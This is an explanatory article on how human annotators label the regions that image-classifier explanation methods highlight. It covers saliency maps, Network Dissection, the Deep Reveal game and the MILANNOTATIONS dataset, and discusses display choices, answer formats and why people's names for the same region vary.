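# How human annotators name what an image classifier highlights, and how reliable their labels are

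## Why explaining an image classifier needs people to name things

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "cat", "church" or "ambulance". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled example images rather than from written rules, so no one can look up what makes a picture count as a cat. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable, have methods for marking the part of a picture that mattered to the network, but these methods don't describe that part in words. One way to produce an explanation is to ask people what they see in the marked part and build the explanation from their answers. Most systems that do this date from 2018 to 2024, with a forerunner in 2014, and automatic methods have since taken over part of the work.

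### What the maps show

A neural network for images consists of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. A *unit* is one component of a layer. It can be a single neuron, a channel that applies one small filter at every position in the image, or a direction that researchers find by combining many neurons. Most work on naming has studied convolutional networks, where each channel produces a grid of numbers for every image. The numbers are high where the image matches the filter and low elsewhere. This grid, enlarged to the size of the image, is the unit's *activation map*.

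A *saliency map* concerns the network's prediction as a whole. It marks the pixels that most influenced the answer "cat". Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, trace the idea to a 2013 method that computes how strongly the score for a category depends on each pixel. Grad-CAM, a widely used method from 2016, starts from activation maps instead. It takes the map A^k of every unit k in the last convolutional layer, uses gradients to estimate a weight w_k for that unit's influence on the score for "cat", and adds the weighted maps together:

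L = Σ_k w_k A^k

An activation map shows how one unit responds to an image, whatever the network predicts, while a saliency map is made for a particular prediction and can combine the effects of hundreds of units.

Suppose the classifier answers "cat" and the saliency map highlights the area around the animal's nose. The network could be using the nose, but Bianchi and colleagues point out that it could equally be using the texture of the fur or the whiskers, since all three are in the same patch of the image. A reader looking at the map will probably conclude that it relies on the nose. A single activation map is ambiguous in the same way, because high numbers at the nose show only where the network responded and how strongly. The difference matters because a classifier that relies on fur might mistake a furry cushion for a cat, and one that relies on whiskers might fail on a photograph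 too blurred to show them.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) write figuratively in *CRAFT* that such maps show "where the model looks but not what it sees". Their example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network classified as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap didn't explain the mistake. CRAFT, which breaks the network's activations into recurring components, found two that drove the prediction. The researchers read them as "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow from a driveway. CRAFT returns only image crops, and people supplied these names after looking at them. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, who include some of the Milan group behind the cat example, later designed a method to find concepts without human help, described in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*. It also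 returns sets of cropped patches, so people still have to name the patterns it finds.

### From a highlighted region to an explanation

In this literature, a *concept* is a property of images that people can recognise and name, such as an object, part, colour, texture or scene. A *label* is the word or phrase someone attaches to a region or a unit. A *semantic explanation* is stated in these labels instead of pixels, and producing one takes four steps.

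| Step | Takes in | Gives out | With the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | The trained network and an image | A map, cut down to a highlighted region | A patch around the nose |
| Describing | The region, in front of several people | Each person's own words | "nose", "muzzle", "whiskers" |
| Reconciliation | Everyone's words | One merged label, or a short ranked list | "nose" |
| Explaining | Labels, predictions and the weight of each region | A statement about the classifier | "The nose counts strongly towards 'cat'" |

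*What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) had already described much the same sequence for SECA, a framework that ends in statistics over many images. Bianchi and colleagues applied theirs to a classifier with ten categories. They took 50 correctly classified images and the last nine convolutional layers, and averaged together the units that responded to the same area, which produced 1,954 maps. Then 210 participants, mostly computer engineering students, typed in what they saw, and software merged the answers. For a photograph of a church, the output was that "steeple", "cross" and "roof" determined the prediction, with "steeple" having the most weight.

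Each step uses only the output of the previous one, so errors carry forward. The annotators see a region but not the network's calculations, and the merging software processes their words without the image. If the network responded to whiskers and all the annotators wrote "nose", they would agree perfectly and their labels would merge smoothly, but the explanation would be false. Researchers therefore need to distinguish *agreement*, which is how consistently annotators give the same label to the same region, from *faithfulness*, which is how well the label matches what the network responds to.

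### Naming from a fixed dictionary

People can also name the concepts in advance. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automatically matched units against Broden, a dataset of images already labeled for 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black".

The procedure treats every unit as if its job were to outline some concept, and scores how well it does. The researchers run all the Broden images through the network and collect the activation maps of unit k. They pick a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. They enlarge each map to the size of the annotated image and keep the pixels at or above the threshold, which gives a mask M_k. They then compare that mask with the outlined area L_c of every concept c, summing over images:

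IoU(k,c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If the unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels, the outlined noses cover 1,500, and 500 pixels fall in both, the union is 2,000 pixels and the score is 500/2,000, or 0.25. The unit gets the label of its best-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two masks of equal size exceed it once they share about 8% of their area.

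Once the dataset exists, labelling another network takes computing time but no new annotators, and the scores are comparable across networks. However, the method can't return a concept the dictionary lacks, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. If the dictionary had outlines for noses but not whiskers, the method would label a whisker unit "nose" if the overlap happened to be large enough. Otherwise it would give the unit no label, making it indistinguishable from a unit with no recognisable meaning.

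The researchers tested the dictionary's labels by showing crowd workers the image patches that most strongly activated units of AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, and asking whether a given phrase described most of them. The workers accepted 71% of the dictionary's labels in the last of those layers but only 37% in the first. For descriptions written by people, they accepted 91% and 82% respectively. This comparison favours the human descriptions, because it covers only units whose human description raters had already accepted. Still, the drop at the first layer is consistent with the dictionary's contents, since early units respond to simple colours and textures, and Broden has 584 classes of object but only 47 textures and 11 colours. Even a reasonable label can differ from what a person would have said. The algorithm labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a human annotator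 had put "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where the human had put "windows".

Labels from the dictionary also depend on human judgment, even though they look like measurements. Someone first had to outline and name the things in the images. One of Broden's main sources is ADE20K, a collection of about 25,000 scenes annotated by a single expert, who added categories as new things came up. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, had the same person redo 61 of the images six months later. On average, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label the second time, and 6.0% differed because the annotator chose another name, such as "truck" instead of "car". Even late in the work, a new object category appeared about once in every 300 outlined objects. Broden's creators then merged synonyms, dropped position words such as "left", ruled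 out 29 words as too general, and discarded any label with fewer than ten example images.

The alternative is open naming, where annotators look at the regions the network highlights and describe them in their own words. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used this approach in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, three years before Network Dissection. They asked crowd workers, who are recruited online and paid by the task, to name the common theme in the images that most strongly activated a unit. They gave the workers no list of terms because they thought a list could bias the answers or hide interesting properties. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, collected many more such descriptions and used them to train a system that writes new ones. The system identified a unit for splashes of water, a concept with no clear equivalent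 in the fixed dictionaries they compared it with.

Annotators who choose their own words can describe the same unit in very different ways. Three people described a single unit in that collection as "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". All three descriptions may well fit the pictures, but they would lead to quite different explanations of why the network classified an image as "cat", so someone has to decide which one to keep.

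### Two senses of "bottleneck"

People supply the words with or without a dictionary. Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, call this heavy reliance on human supervision a common challenge for concept-based methods. It creates two bottlenecks that need different remedies.

One objection to human labeling is the effort it takes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) argued in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer account of the dictionary method, that human evaluation could not scale to networks as large as ResNet, which can have more than a hundred layers. For a single network, this now looks too pessimistic. Hernandez and colleagues collected three descriptions for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, two of them ResNets. At roughly 30 seconds and $0.08 per description, the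 60,000 descriptions come to about 500 hours of work and $4,800 in payments, which many laboratories can afford. The harder problem is that the labels apply only to those networks, so anyone who trains a new one has new units to describe.

The number of units to name per network has also grown. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers now train sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of directions, of which only a few are active at a time. The hope is that each direction will stand for one concept, but Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the evidence remains inconclusive. Whether or not each direction does, there are more directions to name than there were neurons. Explanations of individual images reach the limit of available human labour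 sooner, because every image has its own regions. Bianchi and colleagues suggest using about three to eight regions per layer, partly because more would require too many participants, so scarce labour also limits what annotators see. Vision-language models, which write descriptions of images automatically, greatly reduce the need for this labour.

A semantic explanation can include only what somebody noticed and could put into words. Annotators don't always know the right word, and players in the Milan study reported trouble labelling features whose names they didn't know. Other times the word is too coarse. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) re-examined 722 units in language models that domain experts had labelled by hand, and found only 235 distinct labels. The experts had written "plural nouns" for 101 different units. Those models process text,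 so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to images, but labels averaging three words will lose distinctions in any medium.

Sometimes there may be no word for what the network uses. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues raised this in 2014 with a similar example to the cat. They noted that the parts of a face that matter for recognition might not be the eyes, nose and mouth, which people expect to be meaningful because they have words for them. A network could rely on the strip where nose, fur and whiskers meet, which has no name in English, and an annotator would still write "nose".

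In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human counterpart and even those that seem shared differ on close inspection. They propose coining new words because familiar labels hide these differences. They concede that a long enough description in existing words might capture any concept in principle, but argue that a paragraph-long description is too clumsy to reuse or combine with other words. Their argument seems fair for image labels, since reconciling annotators' labels depends on short answers that can match.

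Evidence from chess suggests that people can learn to recognise a machine's concept before they have a name for it. Researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four of the world's top grandmasters. The result may not extend to image annotators, because the grandmasters were experts who had been taught the concepts, while the annotators in most naming studies got a handful of highlighted pictures and about half a minute.

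## Choosing what to show the annotators

Annotators see a picture made from a unit's numerical values, never the values themselves, and the kind of picture affects the names they give. A *heatmap* lays colours over the whole image, brightest where the values are highest. A *masked image* shows only the highlighted region, and a *crop* is a small rectangle cut out around that region. Researchers can also show several *top-activating images*, the ones in a dataset to which the unit responds most strongly.

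Each display invites its own mistakes. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and one of the images is a photograph of a football match:

| Display | What it helps annotators see | A mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap over the whole image | Where the region is, what surrounds it and which parts are strongest | "soccer field", because the players and the goal are in view |
| Masked image | The region's own colour, texture and outline | "goal", if the annotator guesses the scene and names what should be in it |
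| Crop | Fine detail, enlarged | "carpet", because nothing shows how big the blades are |
| Set of top-activating images | What the images have in common | "sport", if most of them happen to show matches |

### Heatmaps over the whole image

A heatmap keeps the photograph in view, so annotators can usually tell what the highlighted region belongs to. Bianchi and colleagues argue that people who know what a picture shows will probably stop concentrating on the highlighted part. Their example is the "soccer field" label, which isn't exactly wrong but covers far more than the grass. They decided against heatmaps for this reason but didn't test the argument.

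Heatmaps carry information that masks leave out. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, compared heatmaps, contour lines and masks with 90 people, 30 for each display. In each trial, participants saw an outlined object and nine versions of one saliency map, drawn with different settings, and selected every version that captured the object. As the map's measured overlap with the object increased, the number of versions people accepted rose nearly twice as fast with heatmaps and contours as with masks. For a polar bear whose upper and lower body were highlighted separately, one participant accepted six of the heatmaps, and another accepted three of the masks. Zhao and colleagues think the first person ignored the faint colour around the bear and tolerated the dark gap at its waist. The masks had no faint areas to ignore, and the two halves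 of the bear looked disconnected.

These participants knew which object to look for and didn't have to name anything, so the result doesn't show that heatmaps produce better labels. Overlooking gaps might even make labels worse, because an annotator will write "polar bear" when the network may have responded to two patches of white fur.

### Deep Reveal, a guessing game with masked images

To prevent labels like "soccer field", Bianchi and colleagues hid everything outside the highlighted region. They first had to decide which regions to show. In each layer they discarded the units with little or no positive weight towards the predicted category, then grouped units whose maps covered similar areas. Each group C became one map A_C with one weight w_C:

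A_C = Σ_{j∈C} w_j A^j / Σ_{j∈C} w_j

w_C = Σ_{j∈C} w_j

Here A^j is the activation map of unit j and w_j is its Grad-CAM weight. Multiplying each group's map by the group's weight and adding the results gives the Grad-CAM map of all the units that were grouped, so grouping doesn't change the overall map, but discarding units does. In the last layer, the maps that remained contained only 14.6% of the units on average, with 78.4% of the weight. Annotators didn't see the units that carried the remaining weight, about a fifth of the total.

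This procedure produced the 1,954 maps that participants labelled through a web game, Deep Reveal. A player sees a masked image and chooses what it shows from a random selection of the classifier's ten categories. Players who can't tell may request up to five hints, each of which uncovers more of the image and deducts points. After the fifth, they can give up. Players who choose a category then type which features helped them. The researchers put the guess first so that players would focus on what distinguishes the categories, much as a classifier has to. They offered no list of labels, to avoid steering the answers.

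Software then scores each label for a map. It counts the players who gave the label and subtracts 0.1 for every hint they used. If all those players guessed the wrong category, the label gets a quarter of that score. Suppose a map of a church photograph highlights mostly sky, with a little of the steeple. Four players use five hints between them, guess "church" and write "steeple", which scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Four others guess "parachute" without a hint and write "sky", which scores only 4 × 0.25 = 1, although it describes the region better.

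Bianchi and colleagues report a failure of this kind in their church example, where one map from a late layer centres on the sky but has labels that include "steeple" and "cross". They explain that players were trying to guess the category and so named the things that identified it. The scoring rule probably makes this worse, because a label that fits several categories is more likely to come only from people who guessed wrong. Hints add a further risk, because a player may recognise the church from pixels outside the original region, and even five hints reduce that player's contribution by only 0.5.

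The researchers also found near-duplicates among the merged labels. "Cross" and "crucifix" remained separate in the last layer, and "tower" and "steeple" remained separate in earlier layers, although each pair referred to the same thing in the picture.

Players rated the game as easy to use but fairly demanding, and many complained that some masked images were much harder than others. Not every map falls on a distinctive part of the image. Bianchi and colleagues suggest uncovering slightly more of the picture when a map has a low weight. That would make the game fairer, but it would also add context where the region itself gives players the least information.

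In a survey of 165 people, 71% of whom had a background in AI, respondents rated the labelled visualisations 5.82 out of 7 for informativeness, against 5.02 for plain Grad-CAM heatmaps. The two didn't differ significantly in understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness or satisfaction. The ratings don't measure whether the labels were right, since a map that highlights sky but is labelled "steeple" may seem just as informative as a correctly labelled one.

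### Cropped patches

Crops remove even more context than masks, but they suit small details because annotators can see them enlarged. CRAFT returns its concepts as crops. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) describes a similar method that leaves the patch in its original position. The method divides an image into a grid, blacks out one cell at a time and measures how far the score for a concept falls. It then keeps the cell whose removal lowered the score most and blacks out all the others. The chosen patch therefore affected the score, whereas a bright spot on an activation map may not have.

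Rectangular grid cells don't follow the boundaries of concepts. A grid line could run through a cat's nose, and a cell that contains the whole nose will also contain fur. Annotators can't see which part of the cell influenced the classifier, so they are likely to name whatever is most recognisable in it. Crops also hide scale, which makes it easy to confuse materials with similar textures.

### Several images at once

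Showing annotators a second image can resolve an ambiguity in the first. If a unit responds to the area around a cat's nose and also to a furry cushion, fur becomes the best guess. Hernandez and colleagues collected their descriptions by showing annotators sets of top-activating images, and this kind of display is still common. For instance, *NeuronEye* (2026) presents units as top-activating patches from several images, with everything else masked.

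*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much such images help. Participants studied reference images for one unit and then picked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time with real photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images generated to maximise the unit's response, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, participants who saw a single top-activating photograph were right 73% of the time. Showing nine tended to improve accuracy, as did adding photographs that barely activated the unit. Reference images helped less in a different prediction task, for which *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) reported about 66–67% accuracy with every kind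 of image, a small improvement over showing none.

The low-activation photographs may help people choose by elimination, without showing them what the unit detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, but replaced the top-activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another. They could tell from the low-activation images that a unit was not a corn detector, for example, and choose the other picture. Elimination works when there are two options, but an annotator who has ruled out corn still has to think of a word for what the unit does detect.

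Top-activating images can also have too much in common to show which feature the unit responds to. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) includes a set in which the unit could be responding to sky, water or ground. Heatmaps show that it responds to the ground. For another unit, however, the heatmaps mark a monkey's body in one image, its tail in the next and its face in a third. The researchers therefore added a display they call a *feature attack*. A program starts from one of the photographs and changes its pixels step by step to increase the unit's value, which exaggerates whatever the unit responds to. In the monkey images, this made the limbs and tail more prominent.

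They then showed all three displays together to 312 crowd workers. Each of the 1,200 visualisations contained six top-activating images with their heatmaps and feature attacks. Almost all went to five workers, for 5,971 answers in total. Workers wrote one description of up to three words and another of up to fifteen, then rated how easy the task was and how confident they felt. More than 800 visualisations averaged above 3 on both ratings.

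When asked which display was most useful, workers chose the heatmaps in 43.18% of answers, the feature attacks in 17.67%, both in 32.14% and neither in 7%. These figures compare the heatmaps and feature attacks with each other, not with the plain photographs. Because every worker saw all three displays, the figures show what people preferred but not which display led to better names. The units were also unusually easy to visualise. Singla and colleagues took them from a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because its units produce clearer pictures than those of an ordinary network.

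Annotators who find a unit easy to describe may still describe it incorrectly. One unit that workers rated as easy received the short descriptions "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". When Colin and colleagues asked people to describe units of six networks, participants were most confident about DINOv2, at 3.68 out of 5, but their descriptions of its units agreed less than those for any other network. I would therefore not choose a display based on how sure annotators say they feel.

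More photographs might help in some cases. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft also used Singla and colleagues' displays, each looking at two groups of images. Ten could describe the units in both groups. The other four struggled with one group and wanted more than five examples. In some cases, they struggled because the unit seemed to combine two concepts, such as sky and wires.

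Extra examples can't help annotators distinguish two properties that always occur in the same place. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found pairs of units that respond to nearly the same regions of the same images but represent different things, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. Their method changes a unit's value and reconstructs the image, so that a viewer can compare the versions. The photographs didn't show whether one unit that responded to birds' tails represented pale feathers, the tail's pose or flight, but increasing the unit's value turned the tail white.

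To compare displays, Gu and colleagues used an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, in place of human annotators. It had to predict which of two new photographs would activate a unit more. These are the results for one vision network on a collection of bird photographs:

| What the AI model had to go on | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| A written description of the unit | 62.8% |
| Top-activating images with heatmaps | 66.3% |
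| The same, plus reconstructions | 68.2% |
| Top-activating images with heatmaps, plus low-activation images | 73.0% |
| All the images together | 74.8% |

Low-activation images helped the most, but the model was choosing between two pictures, so it could also have picked by elimination. Reconstructions helped less, and on a general collection of photographs they slightly reduced this network's score. The written description did worst, although the same model had written it from the top-activating images. The wording probably lost some detail, and with images the model could also look for a resemblance. It is unknown whether people would benefit from the reconstructions in the same way.

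### How much of the surroundings to show

Showing annotators more of a region's surroundings makes the region easier to recognise, but it also makes it easier to name something outside the region. Annotators can only tell whether a brown vertical strip is a table leg or a tree trunk by seeing the rest of the photograph, but they might then write "forest" instead of "tree trunk".

Automatic methods can make this mistake as well. Some choose a label by comparing whole images with candidate words, and Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, point out that such a method may call a licence-plate unit "car". Their alternative compares each word with the places where the unit responds. They showed 32 people the five top-activating images, with activation maps, for each of 15 units that the two methods had labelled differently.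 Participants chose between the two labels, a random one and "none of the above", and favoured the location-based labels. People can evidently use a map to reject a label that is too broad when they are offered a narrower one, but coming up with the narrower word themselves is harder.

One compromise is to show annotators the surroundings and tell them not to name them. Colin and colleagues gave participants a synthetic image, nine top-activating photographs and nine heatmaps, and warned them that the target might not be the main object. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) includes similar instructions for an AI labeller. The model sees both the masked and original images but must base its answer only on the highlighted region. If the region is tiny, the model should first consider whether the region belongs to a larger object or a background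 such as sky, and decline to answer if it belongs to neither. Such instructions are easy to add, but neither people nor models can be relied on to ignore what they have already recognised.

How much context an annotator needs also depends on the unit. Colin and colleagues found that people gave more plausible descriptions for networks whose units respond in small, concentrated areas. The rank correlation was 0.99, though across only six networks. When a response spreads over half the picture, a mask removes little and a heatmap gives the viewer no obvious place to look.

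None of these experiments randomly assigned people to different displays and compared the names they wrote, so the best display for naming remains a matter of judgment. Showing the context late seems most promising to me. In the user study for *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method for making saliency maps, participants saw a heatmap beside a masked image, said what the object was, and then saw the original photograph. The researchers also controlled how much of the image was visible, so that no method could do better just by revealing more. A naming study could follow the same order and ask for a second description after showing the photograph. If "grass" then became "soccer field", the researchers would know that the second name came from the surroundings.

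## Choosing what to ask and whom to ask

An annotator who sees a highlighted patch of a football pitch might answer "grass", "short grass beside a white line" or just "yes", depending on the question. The question limits how much detail an answer can contain and how easily researchers can compare it with other people's answers. The choice of annotator also matters, because people differ in which names they know and how carefully they work.

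### Answer formats

Researchers can choose between at least five formats:

| Format | Possible answer for the pitch | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | "grass" | Quick to give and easy to match | Colour, texture and position |
| Object plus attributes | "grass; green, short" | A separate record of each property | A poor fit for regions without a recognisable object |
| Free sentence | "short grass beside a white line" | Room for relations and for several things at once | Two people rarely use the same words |
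| Sorting regions into groups, then naming the groups | "lawns", for a group of twelve regions | Names that people choose after comparing regions | Differences within a group |
| Yes/no question | "yes", to "Is the highlight mainly on grass?" | Easy to count | Anything the researchers didn't think to ask about |

One-word answers suit objects better than the simple patterns that early layers respond to. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues let annotators write freely. Adjectives made up 24% of the words for the first layer of one AlexNet but only 10% for the fifth, so the first layer's descriptions would have lost the most if annotators could have given only a noun.

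Those adjectives may describe features that the network's accuracy depends on. Hernandez and colleagues also used their automatic system to describe the units of another classifier, then deleted units a few at a time. Accuracy fell faster when they first deleted the units whose descriptions had the most adjectives or prepositions than when they deleted units at random.

People also need more than one word for things they don't recognise. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024) asked people what they would call the unusual objects in 64 pictures, and they gave answers such as "a plastic object with red stuff on top". Separate fields for the object and its attributes, as in SECA, would still let researchers learn the colour and material from someone who can't name the object.

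Sorting helps when a region is hard to recognise by itself. Barriuso and Torralba (2012), in *Notes on image annotation*, describe a picture that made no sense to Adela Barriuso, although she had outlined and named more than 250,000 objects. She realised that it showed bricks only after looking at other pictures from the same set. However, sorting quickly becomes laborious, since 50 regions make 1,225 possible pairs to compare. Researchers would have to divide a large collection into batches, and one annotator's groups might not match another's.

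### MILANNOTATIONS, a collection of free descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues named their collection of descriptions MILANNOTATIONS. The seven networks learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted mainly by object, or from Places365, a collection of scenes:

| Network | Purpose | Training images | Units described | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classifying images | ImageNet | 1,152 | 0.25 |
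| AlexNet | Classifying images | Places365 | 1,376 | 0.27 |
| ResNet152 | Classifying images | ImageNet | 3,904 | 0.21 |
| ResNet152 | Classifying images | Places365 | 3,904 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN | Generating images | ImageNet | 3,744 | 0.26 |
| BigGAN | Generating images | Places365 | 4,992 | 0.24 |
| DINO | Learning from images without labels | ImageNet | 1,200 | 0.23 |

These counts add up to 20,272 units, although the project's web page gives 17,000. Only about half of the units come from classifiers.

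Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw each unit's 15 top-activating images, with masks marking where the unit's value was in its top 1%. They had to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions" in one sentence, without mentioning the highlighting. They were told that the regions might show the same thing or several different things.

To take part, workers needed at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%. They also had to pass a short test by choosing the best description for each of two units from a network outside the collection. They could write a full sentence, but their descriptions averaged about 4.5 words.

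The agreement scores in the table are averages of BERTScore, which uses a language model to match each word in one description with the most similar word in another. "Car" and "vehicle" therefore count as a partial match, and identical descriptions score 1. Averages of 0.17 to 0.27 are low, but they don't reveal how the descriptions differ. These are the descriptions of three units:

| Unit in | Three annotators' descriptions |
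|---|---|
| ResNet152 (ImageNet) | "chains, poles and animals"; "long, thin objects"; "brown snakes" |
| AlexNet (Places365) | "red objects"; "bright red and yellow objects"; "bright glowing areas that include yellow" |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | "the legs of animals"; "legs of birds and animals"; "upper portion of animal legs" |

The three people who described legs agreed except on how much of the leg to include. The descriptions of the red and yellow unit would lead to different predictions about a plain red car. For the ResNet152 unit, one person listed objects, another named a shape those objects share, and the third mentioned only snakes.

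The instructions may have caused some of these differences. "Summarize everything" suggests a list, but Hernandez and colleagues also describe the task as identifying what the regions have in common, which calls for an answer like "long, thin objects". An annotator who wrote "chains, poles and animals" may have noticed the shared shape but thought the researchers wanted a list. It would be clearer to ask separately what the regions show and what they have in common.

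### Closed questions

Closed questions spare researchers from having to match annotators' different words, because the researchers choose the possible answers. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, used yes-no questions for CRAYON, a method that retrains a classifier to rely less on irrelevant parts of an image. One of their datasets shows most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land, so a classifier can do well in training by looking at the background. They showed people a saliency map for each training image and asked, "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" They included "mainly" so that people wouldn't say yes just because part of the highlight touched the bird.

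Two people judged each map. If both said yes, the retraining trained the classifier to keep using the highlighted area, and if both said no, to avoid it. The researchers didn't use maps with mixed answers to guide the retraining. In total, 5,893 people took part across three datasets. For the bird images, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 28% to 72%, compared with 66% for a method that used boxes around the birds.

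Leaving out the mixed answers did little harm here, since CRAYON worked almost as well with answers for only a tenth of the bird images. Leaving them out would matter more when explaining the classifier. Two people may well disagree because a map covers both the bird and the water, and dropping those maps would make the classifier's reasons look clearer than they are. Agreement between only two people is also weak evidence, because they would agree half the time if they guessed at random.

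Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked workers whether each highlight was on the main object, a separate object or the background. The researchers wanted to find *spurious* features, which often appear alongside an object but aren't part of it, such as the fingers in photographs of sticking plasters. They chose 232 ImageNet categories and the five units that contributed most to each, 1,160 pairs in all. For each pair, workers saw five top-activating images for the unit, with heatmaps and exaggerated versions, next to the category's name, definition and three example photographs.

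Five workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers counted both "separate object" and "background" as spurious, so workers didn't have to agree on which of the two it was. The study found 160 spurious pairs. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the study to all 1,000 categories, which brought the total to 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000.

Workers also had to explain their answers, and the explanations show that a closed question can miss disagreement about what to call a feature. All five workers said that one unit responded to part of a ruffed grouse, a kind of game bird. In their explanations, two mentioned feathers, one mentioned the wing, and the other two wrote only that the highlight was on the bird or inside the object.

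### Why people choose different words

People give different names even to ordinary objects they recognise easily. Every object belongs to several categories, so a young beagle is also a puppy, a dog, a pet and an animal. Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda (2020), in *Object Naming in Language and Vision*, trace the standard account of naming to work published in 1976 by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues. According to this account, people usually prefer a name at the *basic level*, which is neither very general nor very specific, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "sparrow", and "car" rather than "vehicle" or "convertible".

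People sometimes use a more specific name than usual. They tend to call a penguin a "penguin" rather than a "bird" because it isn't a typical bird. They may also name a dog's breed if several dogs are in view and "dog" wouldn't identify the one they mean.

Because annotators prefer basic-level names, they can agree on a label that does not accurately describe what a unit responds to. For example, they may all write "car" for a unit that responds only to convertibles.

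To measure how much names vary, Silberer and colleagues collected ManyNames, a dataset with about 36 names for each of 25,000 objects in photographs. Workers saw a red box around an object and typed the first name that came to mind. Not counting names that only one person gave, each object had 2.9 names on average, and the most common one made up 75% of the answers. At that rate, two people would both give the most common name a little over half the time. The most common name made up 94.5% of the answers for animals and plants but only 59% for people, since the same person can be called a "woman", a "skier" or a "person".

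Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, found much less agreement. They studied five areas, looking at the words people spontaneously chose for things computer users might need to refer to. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 20%. Agreement on names for highlighted regions probably falls between these results. A unit that responds to dogs' faces has an obvious name, but there is no standard term for "lines radiating out from a common nucleus".

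Silberer and colleagues compared the names in ManyNames with those in an earlier dataset, using WordNet, a database of how word meanings are related. About 28% of the differing answers were more general than the earlier name, but for 58% WordNet had no suitable relation, so the names didn't differ mainly in granularity. Some people called a piece of food "toast" and others "dessert", which describes its place in a meal. People also disagreed about whether something was a bed or a bench, and a few named a burger after the basket it came in.

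Some of the apparent variation in names came from people naming different objects. For *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming* (Silberer, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2020), 255 workers checked whether each name fitted the object in the box and whether different names referred to the same thing. One box around a dog also contained a large wheel, and four people had named the wheel. After the researchers removed such mistakes, the average number of names per object fell from 2.9 to 2.2, and the share of the most common name rose to 80%.

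These mistakes can also vary with language. *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023) describes a picture for which some English speakers had wrongly answered "ball". No Mandarin speakers gave that answer, but some answered "acrobatics".

Annotators probably make this kind of mistake more often with saliency maps, which have blurred edges and can cover parts of several objects. If one person writes "dog" and another writes "wheel", the researchers need to know whether the two annotators chose different words for the same region or looked at different parts of it. Showing a second group of people both answers beside the picture could settle this.

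### Crowd workers, trained annotators and domain experts

Barriuso owned a clothing shop in Palma de Mallorca and labelled pictures when there were no customers. She had no training in computer vision. She tried to give the same kind of object the same name every time. As a Spanish speaker working in English, she wrote the words she used in a notebook, at first in the order they came up. When that became too slow to search, she began a new notebook arranged by topic, with a section called "things" for whatever didn't fit elsewhere. Some words still appeared in it twice.

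Even with this system, she had to make many decisions that another annotator could reasonably have made differently. Two Spanish words for different kinds of partition both translated as "screen", which she already used for computers, so she settled on "folding screen" and "shower screen". She called flowers in a pot a "plant" but cut flowers in a jar "flowers". When a cake stood inside a transparent container, she labelled only the container, because her rule was never to label things behind glass. Crowd workers who couldn't see her notebooks would have been unlikely to make all the same choices.

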